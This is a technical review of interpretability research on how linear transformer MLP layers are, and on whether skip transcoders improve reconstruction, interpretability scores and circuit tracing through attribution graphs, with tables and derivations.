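Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, fitted linear maps from the residual stream after one transformer block to the residual stream after the next block. Their linearity score, the $R^2$ of this fit on centred data, was close to 1 in all the decoder models they tested, and the main figure they report is 0.99.

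This is weak evidence about MLP layers. Each block adds its output to the stream, so a map that copies its input already scores very well. If the block's output has 1% of the stream's variance and is uncorrelated with it, copying scores 0.99 even when the output has no linear part. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that block outputs were small compared with the stream, and that the score fell markedly when they subtracted the earlier stream from the later one. Even the lower score doesn't measure the MLP layer alone, because a block's output also includes its attention layer's output.

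### How linear is the MLP layer's own output?

In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) measured the MLP layer by itself. For every block of three small language models, Whipp recorded the layer's inputs and outputs on about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, solved the linear regression exactly and calculated $R^2$ on held-out tokens. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have ordinary GELU layers, while llama-160m has gated SwiGLU layers. All three have $d = 768$ and 12 blocks, numbered from 0.

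| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The averages are 0.57, 0.79 and 0.59, but individual layers vary widely. In GPT-2, an affine map explains almost all the variance in block 2 and barely a fifth in block 8. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function but very different $R^2$ values across their layers, so linearity seems to depend on what each layer learned in training. The sixth block of Pythia-160m, which Paulo and Belrose replaced with a skip transcoder, has an $R^2$ of 0.74.

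The profiles on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles had correlations of at least 0.95 with the Wikipedia results. Individual figures are less certain. For block 10 of GPT-2, Whipp reports 0.67 in the main survey, 0.74 with twice as many tokens and 0.43 in a cross-validation.

A high $R^2$ can also be misleading, because it gives the most weight to the output entries with the most variance. In block 2 of GPT-2, one direction dominates the variance, and the output along that direction is linear in the input. When Whipp calculated $R^2$ separately for each of the 768 output entries, the median was only 0.16. A rank-1 map was enough to reach 90% of the full map's $R^2$. In block 0 of Pythia-160m, much more of the output is linear. The median is 0.89, and a map needs rank 376 to reach 90% of the full map's $R^2$.

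This difference matters more for a skip transcoder than $R^2$ alone. A plain transcoder can reproduce a rank-1 linear map with one or two latents, so adding a dense skip would help very little in block 2 of GPT-2. In block 0 of Pythia-160m, a plain transcoder would need hundreds of active latents to reproduce the linear part. The skip should therefore help most where the linear part is both large and high-rank.

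These three models are tiny by current standards, and there is little evidence on larger ones. Whipp also tested two layers of TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses SwiGLU, and found an $R^2$ of 0.04 to 0.07. But the median $R^2$ for individual output entries was negative, which means that the fitted map predicted at least half of them worse than a constant would. The best affine map can't do worse than a constant on the distribution it is fitted to, so the negative values are probably due to overfitting. The regression fitted 2,049 coefficients for each output entry on at most about 24,000 tokens. The $R^2$ of the best affine map is likely to be higher than Whipp's figure, but nobody knows by how much.

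### What happens when a linear map replaces the layer

A second way to test linearity is to replace the layer with the best affine map and measure how much the model's loss increases. The result is usually reported as a rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) did this one layer at a time in six models, fitting each map on 10,000 tokens. In GPT-2 Large, perplexity rose by between 0.38% and 3.7% across all 36 layers. In Pythia-2.8B, it rose by 1.9% for layer 10 but 513% for layer 0.

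The experiment does not establish Balogh's conclusion that most MLP computation is nearly linear. Replacing a layer with a linear map may raise perplexity only slightly because the layer's output matters little on that text, or because later layers compensate for the error. A fairer test would compare the linear map with removing the layer altogether. Replacing several layers at once also raises perplexity more than the single-layer results suggest. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 4 to 15 raised perplexity by at most 2.5%, but replacing all 12 at once raised it by 246%.

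The variance an affine map explains is a poor guide to how much perplexity rises when the map replaces an MLP layer. In llama-160m, Whipp found that an affine map explained 96% of the variance in block 0, but using it raised perplexity by 76 points from a base of about 41. In GPT-2, the map for block 0 explained only 79% of the variance but raised perplexity by just 2.6 points. Estimates for the same layer can also differ a lot. For block 0 of Pythia-160m, Whipp reports an increase of 52 points, while Balogh reports 16.9%, or about 8 points.

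*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap when approximating layer updates. The overall relative error was 0.41 for linear maps and 0.43 for small MLPs, but the KL divergence from the original model was about twice as high with the linear maps. The nonlinear part of a layer can evidently affect the model's predictions more than its share of the variance suggests.

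### What remains after the linear part

If a linear map fails on only a few tokens, sparse latents should be able to correct it well. Balogh found roughly this pattern in layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium. With a linear map in place of the MLP, the median increase in loss per token was 0.003, but the 95th percentile was 0.45. The worst-affected words in one set of Wikipedia articles barely predicted those in another (correlation 0.04), so the need for nonlinearity seems to depend more on context than on the word itself.

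The part of the layer's output that a linear map misses could follow a smooth curve, in which case adding quadratic terms might work better than adding latents. Belrose and Rigg found that quadratic functions explained over 95% of the output variance of a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, but they left transformers to future work. In language models, however, Whipp found that adding a quadratic term of rank 16 to the best linear map raised $R^2$ by less than 0.01 in the median block, and by only 0.13 at most.

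In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) subtracted the best linear fit from layers of GPT-2 small, then fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the remainder on the tokens where it was largest. The polynomials explained at most 6% of this remainder in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. They used only 50 directions of the input, and Whipp's quadratic term had low rank, so richer polynomials might do better.

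In layer 11, the remainder seemed to come more from neurons acting as switches. One neuron was active on 0.4% of tokens in the quarter with the smallest remainders, but on 80.7% of tokens in the 5% with the largest. Seven others were usually active where the layer was close to linear and usually inactive where it was not. A latent with a threshold can represent such a switch directly, but a low-degree polynomial cannot.

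### Does a trained skip match the best affine map?

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose proposed comparing a trained transcoder's skip matrix with a closed-form linear approximation of the same layer, but nobody appears to have published that comparison. If the skip computed all of the layer's linear part, its matrix would equal the best affine map's matrix $A$, so the comparison would show how much of the linear part the latents still compute.

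Incomplete training could also make the two matrices differ. Gradient descent is slow to fit a linear map when a few directions of the input have far more variance than the rest, as they do in transformers. In block 1 of GPT-2, Whipp found that a linear layer trained for 3,000 steps reached an $R^2$ of about 0.25, while the exact solution reached 0.95. Closing the gap took around 50,000 steps. Paulo and Belrose's run of 8 billion tokens was about 61,000 steps, so their skip may well have converged. In a much shorter run, the latents might represent part of the linear map because the skip had not yet learned it.

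Researchers could separate the two causes by freezing a trained transcoder's latents and solving exactly for the skip that minimizes the error. If the error barely changed, training had already found the best skip for those latents, and any remaining difference from $A$ would come from how the MLP's output was split between the latents and the skip.

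## Do skip transcoders reconstruct better without making latents harder to interpret?

Many MLP layers have a linear part that a skip matrix could take over. To show that this helps in practice, researchers have to train sparse models with and without a skip, then compare how accurately they reconstruct the layer and how well people can interpret their latents. Two research groups have published reconstruction comparisons, but only one has also compared interpretability.

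### The original comparison

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on Pythia 160M, using 8 billion tokens of text and between 32 and 128 active latents. They scored samples of about 500 latents with Llama 3.1 70B. With 32 active latents, the results were:

| Sparse model | Loss increase | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.10 | 74.6 |
| Transcoder | 1.23 | 85.4 |
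| Skip transcoder | 0.73 | 86.4 |

Going from an SAE to a plain transcoder raised the fuzzing score by 10.8 points but made the loss slightly worse. Adding the skip then cut the loss increase by 41% and raised the fuzzing score by one more point. Nearly all of the improvement in interpretability therefore came from predicting the layer's output from its input, while the skip accounted for all of the improvement in loss.

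A one-point gain is too small to show that the skip makes latents easier to interpret. If the scores of individual latents have a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between the averages of two samples of 500 has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The true effect could then be anywhere from a drop of 0.5 points to a gain of 2.5. The result does make a large drop unlikely, which is enough to support Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose's claim that the skip doesn't harm interpretability.

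The skip also improved reconstruction. At layer 4, the share of variance explained rose from 74.3% to 87.4%, which cut the FVU by about half, from 25.7% to 12.6%. In Whipp's regressions on block 4 of the same model, the best affine map explained 72% of the variance on Wikipedia text without any latents. If the two studies number the layers in the same way, the plain transcoder did barely better than an affine map. The skip transcoder left less than half as much variance unexplained as the affine map did, so its latents explained variance that the map could not.

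In the evaluation, the plain transcoder increased the loss more with 64 active latents (1.46) than with 32 (1.23). Extra latents should help, or at worst do nothing, because training can make their contributions very small. The 64-latent transcoder may have trained badly, or it may have reduced the squared error in ways that did not help the language model's predictions. Either way, the plain baseline is not reliable to two decimal places. The unexpected difference of 0.23 is nearly half the skip transcoder's advantage of 0.50 at 32 latents. The skip probably reduces the loss, but this comparison doesn't establish by how much.

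### Does the skip transcoder dominate the alternatives?

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose conclude that skip transcoders Pareto-dominate SAEs, meaning that they are at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. On Pythia 160M with 32 active latents, the skip transcoder beats the SAE on both loss and fuzzing score. A plain transcoder has a better fuzzing score than the SAE but a worse loss, and adding the skip connection removes this disadvantage.

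The skip transcoder also does better than the plain transcoder on both measures, although the difference in fuzzing score is within the likely sampling error.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose compared only SAEs and skip transcoders on larger models, including Gemma 2 2B. A skip transcoder differs from an SAE both in what it predicts and in having a skip, so these experiments cannot show how much the skip contributes. On Pythia 160M the skip accounted for the whole improvement in loss, but this may not be true of Gemma, because its MLP layers are gated and the linear share of a layer varies widely even between small models with the same width and depth. A transcoder without a skip might also have beaten the SAE on some of the larger models.

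The claim that skip transcoders dominate also depends on the choice of measures. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose ran two further tests, sparse probing and feature absorption, with mixed results.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a known concept. Researchers train a simple classifier on labelled text, such as passages marked as French or not French, and let it use only one or a few latents. If a latent represents the concept cleanly, the classifier should do well.

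A skip connection could lower this score without making the transcoder worse. For example, an MLP layer might read the direction for French text and output a rotated copy of it. A plain transcoder needs a latent to do this, and a probe would find that latent. In a skip transcoder, the skip matrix can do the rotation instead, so the latent may never form. The probe would then fail to detect French, even though the transcoder reproduces the rotated copy exactly.

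Feature absorption is a failure in which a latent for a general concept stays inactive on some of the concept's examples because more specific latents already represent the concept there. A transcoder might have a latent for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". If the "short" latent also writes the direction for an initial S, the general latent can stay off on that word. Someone who looked only at the general latent would wrongly conclude that it represents an initial S except in "short". Absorption lets the transcoder use one fewer active latent. Adding a skip does not remove this incentive, so there is little reason to expect it to prevent absorption.

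Later work also casts doubt on sparse probing as a test. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran 113 classification tasks on eight language models, using probes limited to one unit. In every model, a single neuron on average matched or beat a single latent from the best available transcoder. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The gap ranged from 0.011 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.071 in Gemma 2 2B, where neurons scored 0.851 and the transcoder 0.780.

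Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested 1,500 two-word phrases, and the transcoders did better. The neurons' average AUC was still 0.988, but almost none of the chosen neurons were active on the target phrase in the passage that activated them most strongly, compared with 75.6% of the transcoder latents. A probe can evidently score almost perfectly with a unit that represents something else, so a modest difference in probing scores is weak evidence of how well a skip transcoder's latents represent concepts.

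### Gemma Scope 2 tests the skip on newer models

Gemma Scope 2 partly fills the gap that the original evaluation left on larger models. McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained transcoders and cross-layer transcoders on Gemma 3, with and without a skip. For both designs, the skip lowered FVU at a given number of active latents (L0).

This is the most independent evidence for the skip, because it comes from a group outside EleutherAI and uses newer language models and JumpReLU latents instead of TopK. The result for cross-layer transcoders is also new. These already reconstruct each layer's output with latents from that layer and all earlier ones, which could have left little for a skip to improve.

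McDougall and colleagues present the comparison as curves and give no figures for the size of the improvement. They also found the skip helpful in attribution graphs, but they do not report how it affects the loss increase. Their penalty on latents that activate very often may handicap the plain transcoders, so the skip might help less in training that allowed such latents.

Gemma Scope 2 does not compare the interpretability of transcoders with and without a skip. McDougall and colleagues report automated interpretability scores for SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B, where more frequently active latents scored slightly lower and the SAE's width and L0 had no significant effect. The claim that the skip does not harm interpretability therefore still depends on the original experiments on Pythia 160M.

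Other researchers could test it on the released models, because Gemma Scope 2 includes both versions of every transcoder:

| Released models | Gemma 3 sizes | Layers | Approximate widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, full set | All five | Every layer | 16,000 and 262,000 | 10 and 100 |
| Transcoders, wider sweep | All five | Four per model | 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 | 10, 50 and 150 |
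| Cross-layer transcoders | 270M and 1B | All layers together | 262,000 and 524,000 | 50 and 150 |

Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, so the full set alone contains 136 matched pairs for it. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned the original transcoders on chat data and released these versions for the instruction-tuned models. They trained extra copies from different random starting values for one combination of width and L0 in the wider sweep and one for the cross-layer transcoders. Researchers could use these copies to check whether the skip's advantage is larger than the ordinary variation between training runs.

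According to the model card for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the folder for the four-layer sweep holds "transcoders (or skip-transcoders)", so users have to check which version they are loading.

Running a transcoder with the wrong activation function can ruin a comparison. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a public skip transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B whose release does not state the activation function. Its FVU was 0.15 with TopK but 0.99 with ReLU, which is hardly better than always returning the average output.

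They also measured how many of this skip transcoder's latents closely match a single MLP neuron. Two thirds of the way through the model, 11.7% of the latents did, and these accounted for 54.8% of all latent activity. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 16.2% and 59.2% in a TopK transcoder of the same width, which they do not describe as having a skip. The language models and sparsity levels differ, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that a skip leads to a very different kind of latent.

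### A lower FVU with no gain in behaviour

The nearest thing to a null result comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who added a skip to their replacement built from each layer's $k$ most active neurons. They treated the positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate units. If $y_k$ is the output of the selected neurons, the basic replacement and the version with a skip are

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y_k + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y_k + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b$$

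They trained both versions for 10,000 steps to jointly reduce the FVU and the KL divergence from the original model. The skip lowered the FVU in every language model and at every value of $k$. Adding the skip, a single dense matrix, moved the pruned neurons' FVU from above that of transcoders to below it.

The skip helped to reproduce the layer's output but did not improve the KL divergence, so the better reconstruction made no measurable difference to the model's predictions. This can happen when much of the output's variance has little effect on later layers.

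The result seems to conflict with the original evaluation, where the skip reduced the loss increase from 1.23 to 0.73. But Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained only on squared error, so the skip was the only change that could bring the predictions closer to the original model's. The pruned neurons already had a dense matrix, $W_{\text{recon}}$, trained partly on KL divergence, so the skip may have had little left to correct.

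A short period of fine-tuning might therefore provide much of the skip's benefit. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a plain transcoder and a skip transcoder on KL divergence, then comparing them again. If the gap closed, the skip would mainly be a remedy for training on squared error, whereas a remaining gap would mean that the linear path supplies something the latents can't easily learn.

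Stepan Shabalin co-authored both the neuron experiment and the original skip transcoder paper, so the less favourable result does not come from a rival group.

FVU and KL divergence also measure only a replacement's output on ordinary text, not how it responds to changes in its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by comparing the Jacobian of a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder with that of the MLP in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The rank argument suggests that a skip should raise this similarity, which would be easy to check with the matched pairs in Gemma Scope 2.

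### Interpretability scores ignore the skip

A more basic problem with every claim that the skip doesn't reduce interpretability is that the automated scores only measure how well people or language models can explain the latents. The skip is not a latent, so the scores leave out any computation that moves from the latents into the skip.

Suppose a plain transcoder has 32 active latents on each token. Four are dense latents that help to imitate a linear map, and their explanations score 55. The other 28 score 90. The average over active latents is

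$$\frac{4 \times 55 + 28 \times 90}{32} \approx 85.6$$

If a skip takes over the work of the four dense latents, and four ordinary latents that also score 90 replace them, the average rises to 90. It rises because it leaves out the linear map, which nobody understands any better than before.

The fuzzing and detection tests could not score the skip, because they measure how well an explanation predicts where a unit is active, and the skip is active on every token. The explanation "always active" would predict this perfectly without describing what the matrix does. Splitting the matrix into separate directions does not help, because each direction has a nonzero value on almost every token.

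The fuzzing score could leave out much of the layer's computation. In layer 4 of Pythia 160M, the skip transcoder explained 87.4% of the variance, and Whipp's best affine map explained 72% in what is probably the same layer. If the trained skip were equal to that affine map, the latents would add only about 15 percentage points of explained variance, and the fuzzing score would apply only to that contribution. The trained skip may differ from the best affine map, so the real split could be quite different, and we can't determine it from the published scores.

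Supporters of the skip can reasonably reply that when a plain transcoder uses latents to imitate a linear map, explanations of those latents can predict their activity well but still misdescribe the layer, which has no separate rule for each feature. On this view, the plain transcoder's score is the inflated one, and the skip removes latents that should not have counted as discoveries.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on what the skip carries. Leaving the skip out of the score does little harm if it applies a general transformation that matters equally for all text. But if it carries information that determines particular answers, the explanation is missing that information even when the latents score well. An average over latents cannot distinguish these cases.

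### What happened when researchers removed another hiding place

A related experiment shows that restricting uninterpretable computation in one part of a sparse model can move it to another. The exact strength of a latent's activation may carry information that its explanation misses. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) describe a latent that activated strongly inside the documentation of Python functions but weakly in many unrelated contexts. They tried to eliminate these weak, confusing activations by training skip transcoders whose latents could only be 0 or 1.

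They trained binary and ordinary skip transcoders on the small language model SmolLM2-135M, with three random starts for each setting. For interpretability, they sampled 100 latents from each of four layers and tested each explanation on 50 passages on which the latent was active and 50 random ones on which it was not. They reported the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the active passages that the scoring model classified correctly, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the active passages it missed.

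When every latent counted equally, the binary latents matched or beat the ordinary ones on fuzzing at every layer and sparsity level. But the binary transcoders reconstructed the layer less accurately and increased the loss more, and training produced some latents that were active extremely often. In layer 9, one binary latent was active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no ordinary latent was active on more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it was active, the binary transcoders lost their advantage and were often slightly worse.

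Their explanation is that the information once carried by weak activations had moved into these very frequent latents. The pattern did not hold on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, where, in a single training run, the binary transcoder scored higher on fuzzing both without weighting (0.880 against 0.779) and with it (0.801 against 0.658).

Both kinds of transcoder in the study had a skip, so the study cannot show what the skip contributes, but it does show why the choice of average matters. On SmolLM2-135M, an unweighted score made binary latents look like a clear improvement. Weighting by frequency revealed the drawback because the displaced computation was still in latents. Neither score would measure computation displaced into a skip.

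The study also suggests that high scores can overstate how well an explanation fits a latent. Quirke and colleagues examined a binary latent with perfect fuzzing and detection scores, whose explanation described the verb "search" and its variants. But the latent was inactive on several uses of these words in the passages. The test missed these cases because it used random passages as negative examples, and these rarely contain "search". Negative examples that resemble the positive ones would make the test harder and might lower the scores of plain and skip transcoders by different amounts.

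Latents with higher scores also don't necessarily have a larger effect on the language model's performance. Quirke and colleagues sorted the binary latents in layer 9 into groups by fuzzing score, so that each group had about the same total number of activations, and switched off one group at a time. The loss rose by nearly the same amount for almost every group. Only two groups with very high scores had a larger effect. An average fuzzing score of 86 therefore doesn't mean that people understand 86% of what the latents contribute, even leaving aside what the skip contributes.

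### Testing explanations by their effect on the model

A more demanding test replaces the latents' real activations with activations predicted from the explanations. When Paulo and Belrose did this for every latent of their skip transcoder, the result was about as bad as zeroing the MLP output.

When they replaced only some of the latents, choosing those with the highest detection scores hurt the model's performance less than choosing at random. Higher-scoring explanations were also more accurate about both when a latent was active and when it was not, so the scores do help identify better explanations. But without rescaling the predicted activations, the explanations were too imprecise to replace even 20% of the latents while preserving the model's performance.

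The same approach could show how much the skip contributes, but it would need a more careful baseline. Paulo and Belrose compare their result with setting the whole MLP output to zero, and also with predicting that every latent is inactive. For a skip transcoder these are different interventions. If every latent is inactive, the output is still

$$W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

The language model's loss with this output would show how well the unexplained part of the transcoder works by itself. Comparing it with the loss with the full skip transcoder would show how much the latents add, which limits how much of the model's behaviour a score for those latents can explain.

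## How is a circuit traced through a skip connection?

Researchers trace circuits to learn how latents work together to produce an answer, which scores for individual latents do not show. For one prompt, they calculate how much each active latent contributed to later latents and to the predicted token. A latent's direct contribution to a later one travels only through the residual stream and the attention layers with plain transcoders, but with skip transcoders it can also pass through the skip matrix of every MLP layer in between.

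### What an attribution graph contains

Ameisen and colleagues arrange these contributions in an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the latents active at each token position, the most likely next tokens, and the transcoders' errors. Each edge is the direct effect of one node on another.

An error node is the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output at one layer and position, $\varepsilon = y - \hat{y}$. Adding it back restores the layer's original output, so every later latent receives the same input as in the original model. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the transcoder can't be used to trace where the missing part came from. A path traced back from the answer therefore ends if it reaches an error node.

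In *circuit-tracer*, a paper on the open-source library of the same name, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) used such a graph to study how Gemma 2 2B names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found latents for Texas between the Dallas token and the answer "Austin". To test their reading of the graph, they multiplied the activations of the Texas latents by −4 and set latents for California to ten times their usual value. The model's top answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

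### How freezing makes the edges linear

One latent's contribution to another is easy to calculate if everything between them is linear. Attention patterns and normalisation prevent this linearity even after transcoders have replaced the MLP layers. Attention patterns are the weights that determine how much each position takes from each earlier one, and normalisation divides a vector by its size. Both depend on the whole prompt.

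Ameisen and colleagues freeze both at the values they have on the prompt. In code, this means detaching them from the gradient, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes. A frozen attention head then moves vectors between positions through a fixed matrix, and frozen normalisation multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix $N$. The only nonlinear steps left are the latents' own activation functions. The edge from latent $i$ to latent $j$ is

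$$A_{i \to j} = f_i\; e_j^{\top} J\, d_i$$

where $f_i$ is the first latent's activation, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $e_j$ the other latent's encoder direction. The matrix $J$ is the Jacobian of the frozen model between the two layers. It adds up all the linear paths from one to the other. At each layer on a path, the vector either stays where it is in the residual stream or moves through an attention head.

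If the vector stays at one position and we ignore normalisation, the Jacobian $J$ is the identity and the edge becomes $f_i(d_i \cdot e_j)$, the formula that Dunefsky and colleagues used. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), including the Jacobian makes attributions more reliable.

The edges into a latent, plus a constant, add up to its pre-activation, the value its encoder produces before the activation function. Like the simpler formula, they assume fixed attention patterns. With TopK latents, they also assume that the set of $k$ largest latents is fixed, as *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) points out.

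Hanna and colleagues calculate all the edges into a latent with a single backward pass from its encoder direction. The pass stops at the output of each earlier MLP layer. With plain transcoders, stopping there is correct because the latents, the error node and a constant account for the layer's entire output.

### The product formula

A skip transcoder's output also contains a part that depends linearly on the residual stream, so the backward pass has to continue through that part. If $r$ is the stream before an MLP layer, the transcoder's input is $Nr$, and the stream after the layer is

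$$r_{\text{next}} = (I + W_{\text{skip}}N)\,r + W_{\text{dec}}f + b + \varepsilon$$

Any vector that an earlier latent wrote into $r$ therefore comes out multiplied by $I + W_{\text{skip}}N$. Suppose that latent $i$ is in layer $s$, latent $j$ is in layer $t$ at the same position, and attention carries nothing between them. With $S^{\ell} = W_{\text{skip}}^{\ell}N^{\ell}$ for each layer in between, the edge is

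$$A_{i \to j} = f_i\; e_j^{\top} N^{t}\,(I + S^{t-1})\cdots(I + S^{s+1})\,d_i$$

With two layers in between, the product expands to

$$(I + S^{2})(I + S^{1}) = I + S^{1} + S^{2} + S^{2}S^{1}$$

The vector can stay in the residual stream, pass through either skip, or pass through both. Each additional layer doubles the number of terms, so $n$ layers give $2^n$. An edge from the first to the last of Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers has 32 layers in between, and therefore more than four billion terms.

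The $n + 1$ attention layers between the two latents each contribute another factor. Even if each attention layer counts as one matrix rather than as many separate heads, the number of terms rises to $2^{2n+1}$.

Multiplying by one factor at a time gives the edge in only $n$ steps, even when the expansion is large. But the result is hard to interpret, because it is a single number that doesn't show which terms produced it.

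### A two-dimensional example

Take a residual stream with two dimensions and a source latent that writes $(1, 0)$ with activation 2. There is one layer between the source and two target latents. Latent A reads $(1, 0)$ and latent B reads $(0, 1)$. Normalisation changes nothing in this example, and the middle layer's skip matrix is

$$W_{\text{skip}} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

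The source adds $(2, 0)$ to the stream. Without a skip, this vector reaches the targets unchanged, giving an edge of 2 to A and 0 to B. The skip maps $(2, 0)$ to $(-1, 1.2)$ and adds the result to the stream, which now holds $(1, 1.2)$. The edge to A falls to 1, and the edge to B rises to 1.2.

A plain transcoder could produce the same effect with a latent in the middle layer that reads $(1, 0)$ and writes $(-0.5, 0.6)$. This relay latent has an activation of 2, so it contributes −1 to A and 1.2 to B.

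| Contribution | Plain transcoder: A | Plain transcoder: B | Skip transcoder: A | Skip transcoder: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edge from the source | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Edge from the relay latent | −1 | 1.2 | none | none |
| Total | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The totals agree, but the plain transcoder's graph has an extra node, the relay latent. A person can look up the passages that activate this latent, label it, and switch it off to see whether B still responds. The skip transcoder's graph has only an edge from the source to B, even though what the source writes doesn't overlap with what B reads.

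If two middle layers have this same skip matrix, the four terms of the expansion contribute 2, −1, −1 and 0.5 to A, and 0, 1.2, 1.2 and −0.6 to B. The graph gives only the totals, which are 0.5 for A and 1.8 for B.

The dot product $d_i \cdot e_j$ is the wrong formula here because it ignores the skip. In this example, it gives edges of 2 and 0 whether or not there is a skip. Researchers who reuse this formula from plain transcoder code on skip transcoders will leave out everything that the skips carry.

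### Effective decoders

In the example, the source latent seems to write twice, $(1, 0)$ in its own layer and $(-0.5, 0.6)$ in the next. A latent of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) does write to several layers, because it has a separate decoder direction for each later layer. In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues described a set of skip transcoders as an "effective CLT". Each latent has "effective decoders" in later layers, which are its original decoder direction as transformed by the skips.

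Ignoring attention, the effective decoder of latent $i$ at a later layer $m$ is

$$D_i^{m} = S^{m}\big(D_i^{s} + D_i^{s+1} + \dots + D_i^{m-1}\big), \qquad D_i^{s} = d_i$$

The sum in brackets is everything in the stream at layer $m$ that traces back to latent $i$. In the example with two middle layers, the effective decoders are $(-0.5, 0.6)$ and $(-0.25, 0.3)$. Adding both to the original $(1, 0)$ gives $(0.25, 0.9)$, and multiplying by the activation of 2 gives the edges of 0.5 and 1.8.

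The product formula can then be rewritten as a sum:

$$A_{i \to j} = f_i\; e_j^{\top} N^{t} \sum_{m=s}^{t-1} D_i^{m}$$

Edges between CLT latents have the same form. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces circuits with a CLT. For each layer a latent writes to, it multiplies the latent's decoder by the Jacobian from that layer to the target, then sums the results.

CLTs are large because of these decoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with L layers has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as single-layer transcoders with the same number of latents. They suggest that linear maps from layer to layer, shared by all latents, might capture most of the benefit. Skip matrices are shared maps of this kind, and each layer needs only one.

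However, a CLT learns each latent's later decoders separately, while a skip transcoder's effective decoders are determined by the direction the latent writes in and the later skip matrices. Two latents in the same layer that write in the same direction therefore have the same effective decoders, even if the original model processes the two features differently in later layers. A CLT latent can also write nothing at a given layer. An effective decoder is zero only if the skip matrix happens to map its input to zero, and the skip matrix was trained to imitate its own layer, without regard to latents in earlier layers.

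A cross-layer transcoder also passes on only what its latents detect, whereas a skip matrix transforms everything in the residual stream, including token embeddings, attention outputs and errors.

### What changes for someone reading the graph

The most visible change should be fewer relay latents, with longer direct edges in their place. McDougall and colleagues consider this an advantage and expect "cleaner attributions" from skip transcoders. Where the relay latents only copied or rotated a feature, replacing them with one edge makes the graph easier to read and probably loses little.

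The drawback is that edges are harder to interpret. With plain transcoders, an edge between two latents at the same position usually means that the later one reads what the earlier one wrote, either directly or through attention. The later latent may instead be reading the output of several MLP layers in between when the transcoders have skip connections.

On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found shortcut paths in Gemma 2 2B that led straight from Dallas to Austin, in addition to the route through Texas. With the plain transcoders available for that model, a direct edge is evidence that no MLP layer in between was needed for that part of the effect. A skip transcoder's graph could contain the same edge because the MLP layers in between carried the effect linearly. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to recalculate the edge with some of the skips switched off.

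Terms of opposite sign can also cancel. If the residual path contributes 2 to an edge and a skip contributes −2, the edge is zero and drops out when researchers prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues' default settings remove about 90% of nodes, so weak connections seldom survive. The plain transcoder's graph would show the source and the relay latent affecting the target in opposite directions. Zero is the correct net effect, but it hides the fact that the middle layer cancelled the residual path's contribution.

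CLTs can also leave real intermediate steps out of the graph, because an early latent can write directly to a late layer. A one-week study published on LessWrong, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, reports that CLTs learn latents that bypass intermediate computation, and that common sparsity penalties encourage this.

This problem affects a skip transcoder less in one respect. Its long edges pass through the middle layers, and each factor in the product belongs to a particular layer, so a researcher can tell which layers did the linear computation. But training on squared error also favors a skip that approximates a nonlinear step, and the graph then shows that step as part of a linear path. Paulo and colleagues did not expect the skip to interfere with circuit discovery, but they did not trace any circuits to check.

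### Errors carried forward

The skip matrix cannot distinguish between what a latent wrote and what an earlier transcoder missed. Adding the error vector back to the residual stream therefore passes it through every later skip. For an error $\varepsilon$ in layer $s$, the edge to latent $j$ is

$$A_{\varepsilon \to j} = e_j^{\top} N^{t}\,(I + S^{t-1})\cdots(I + S^{s+1})\,\varepsilon$$

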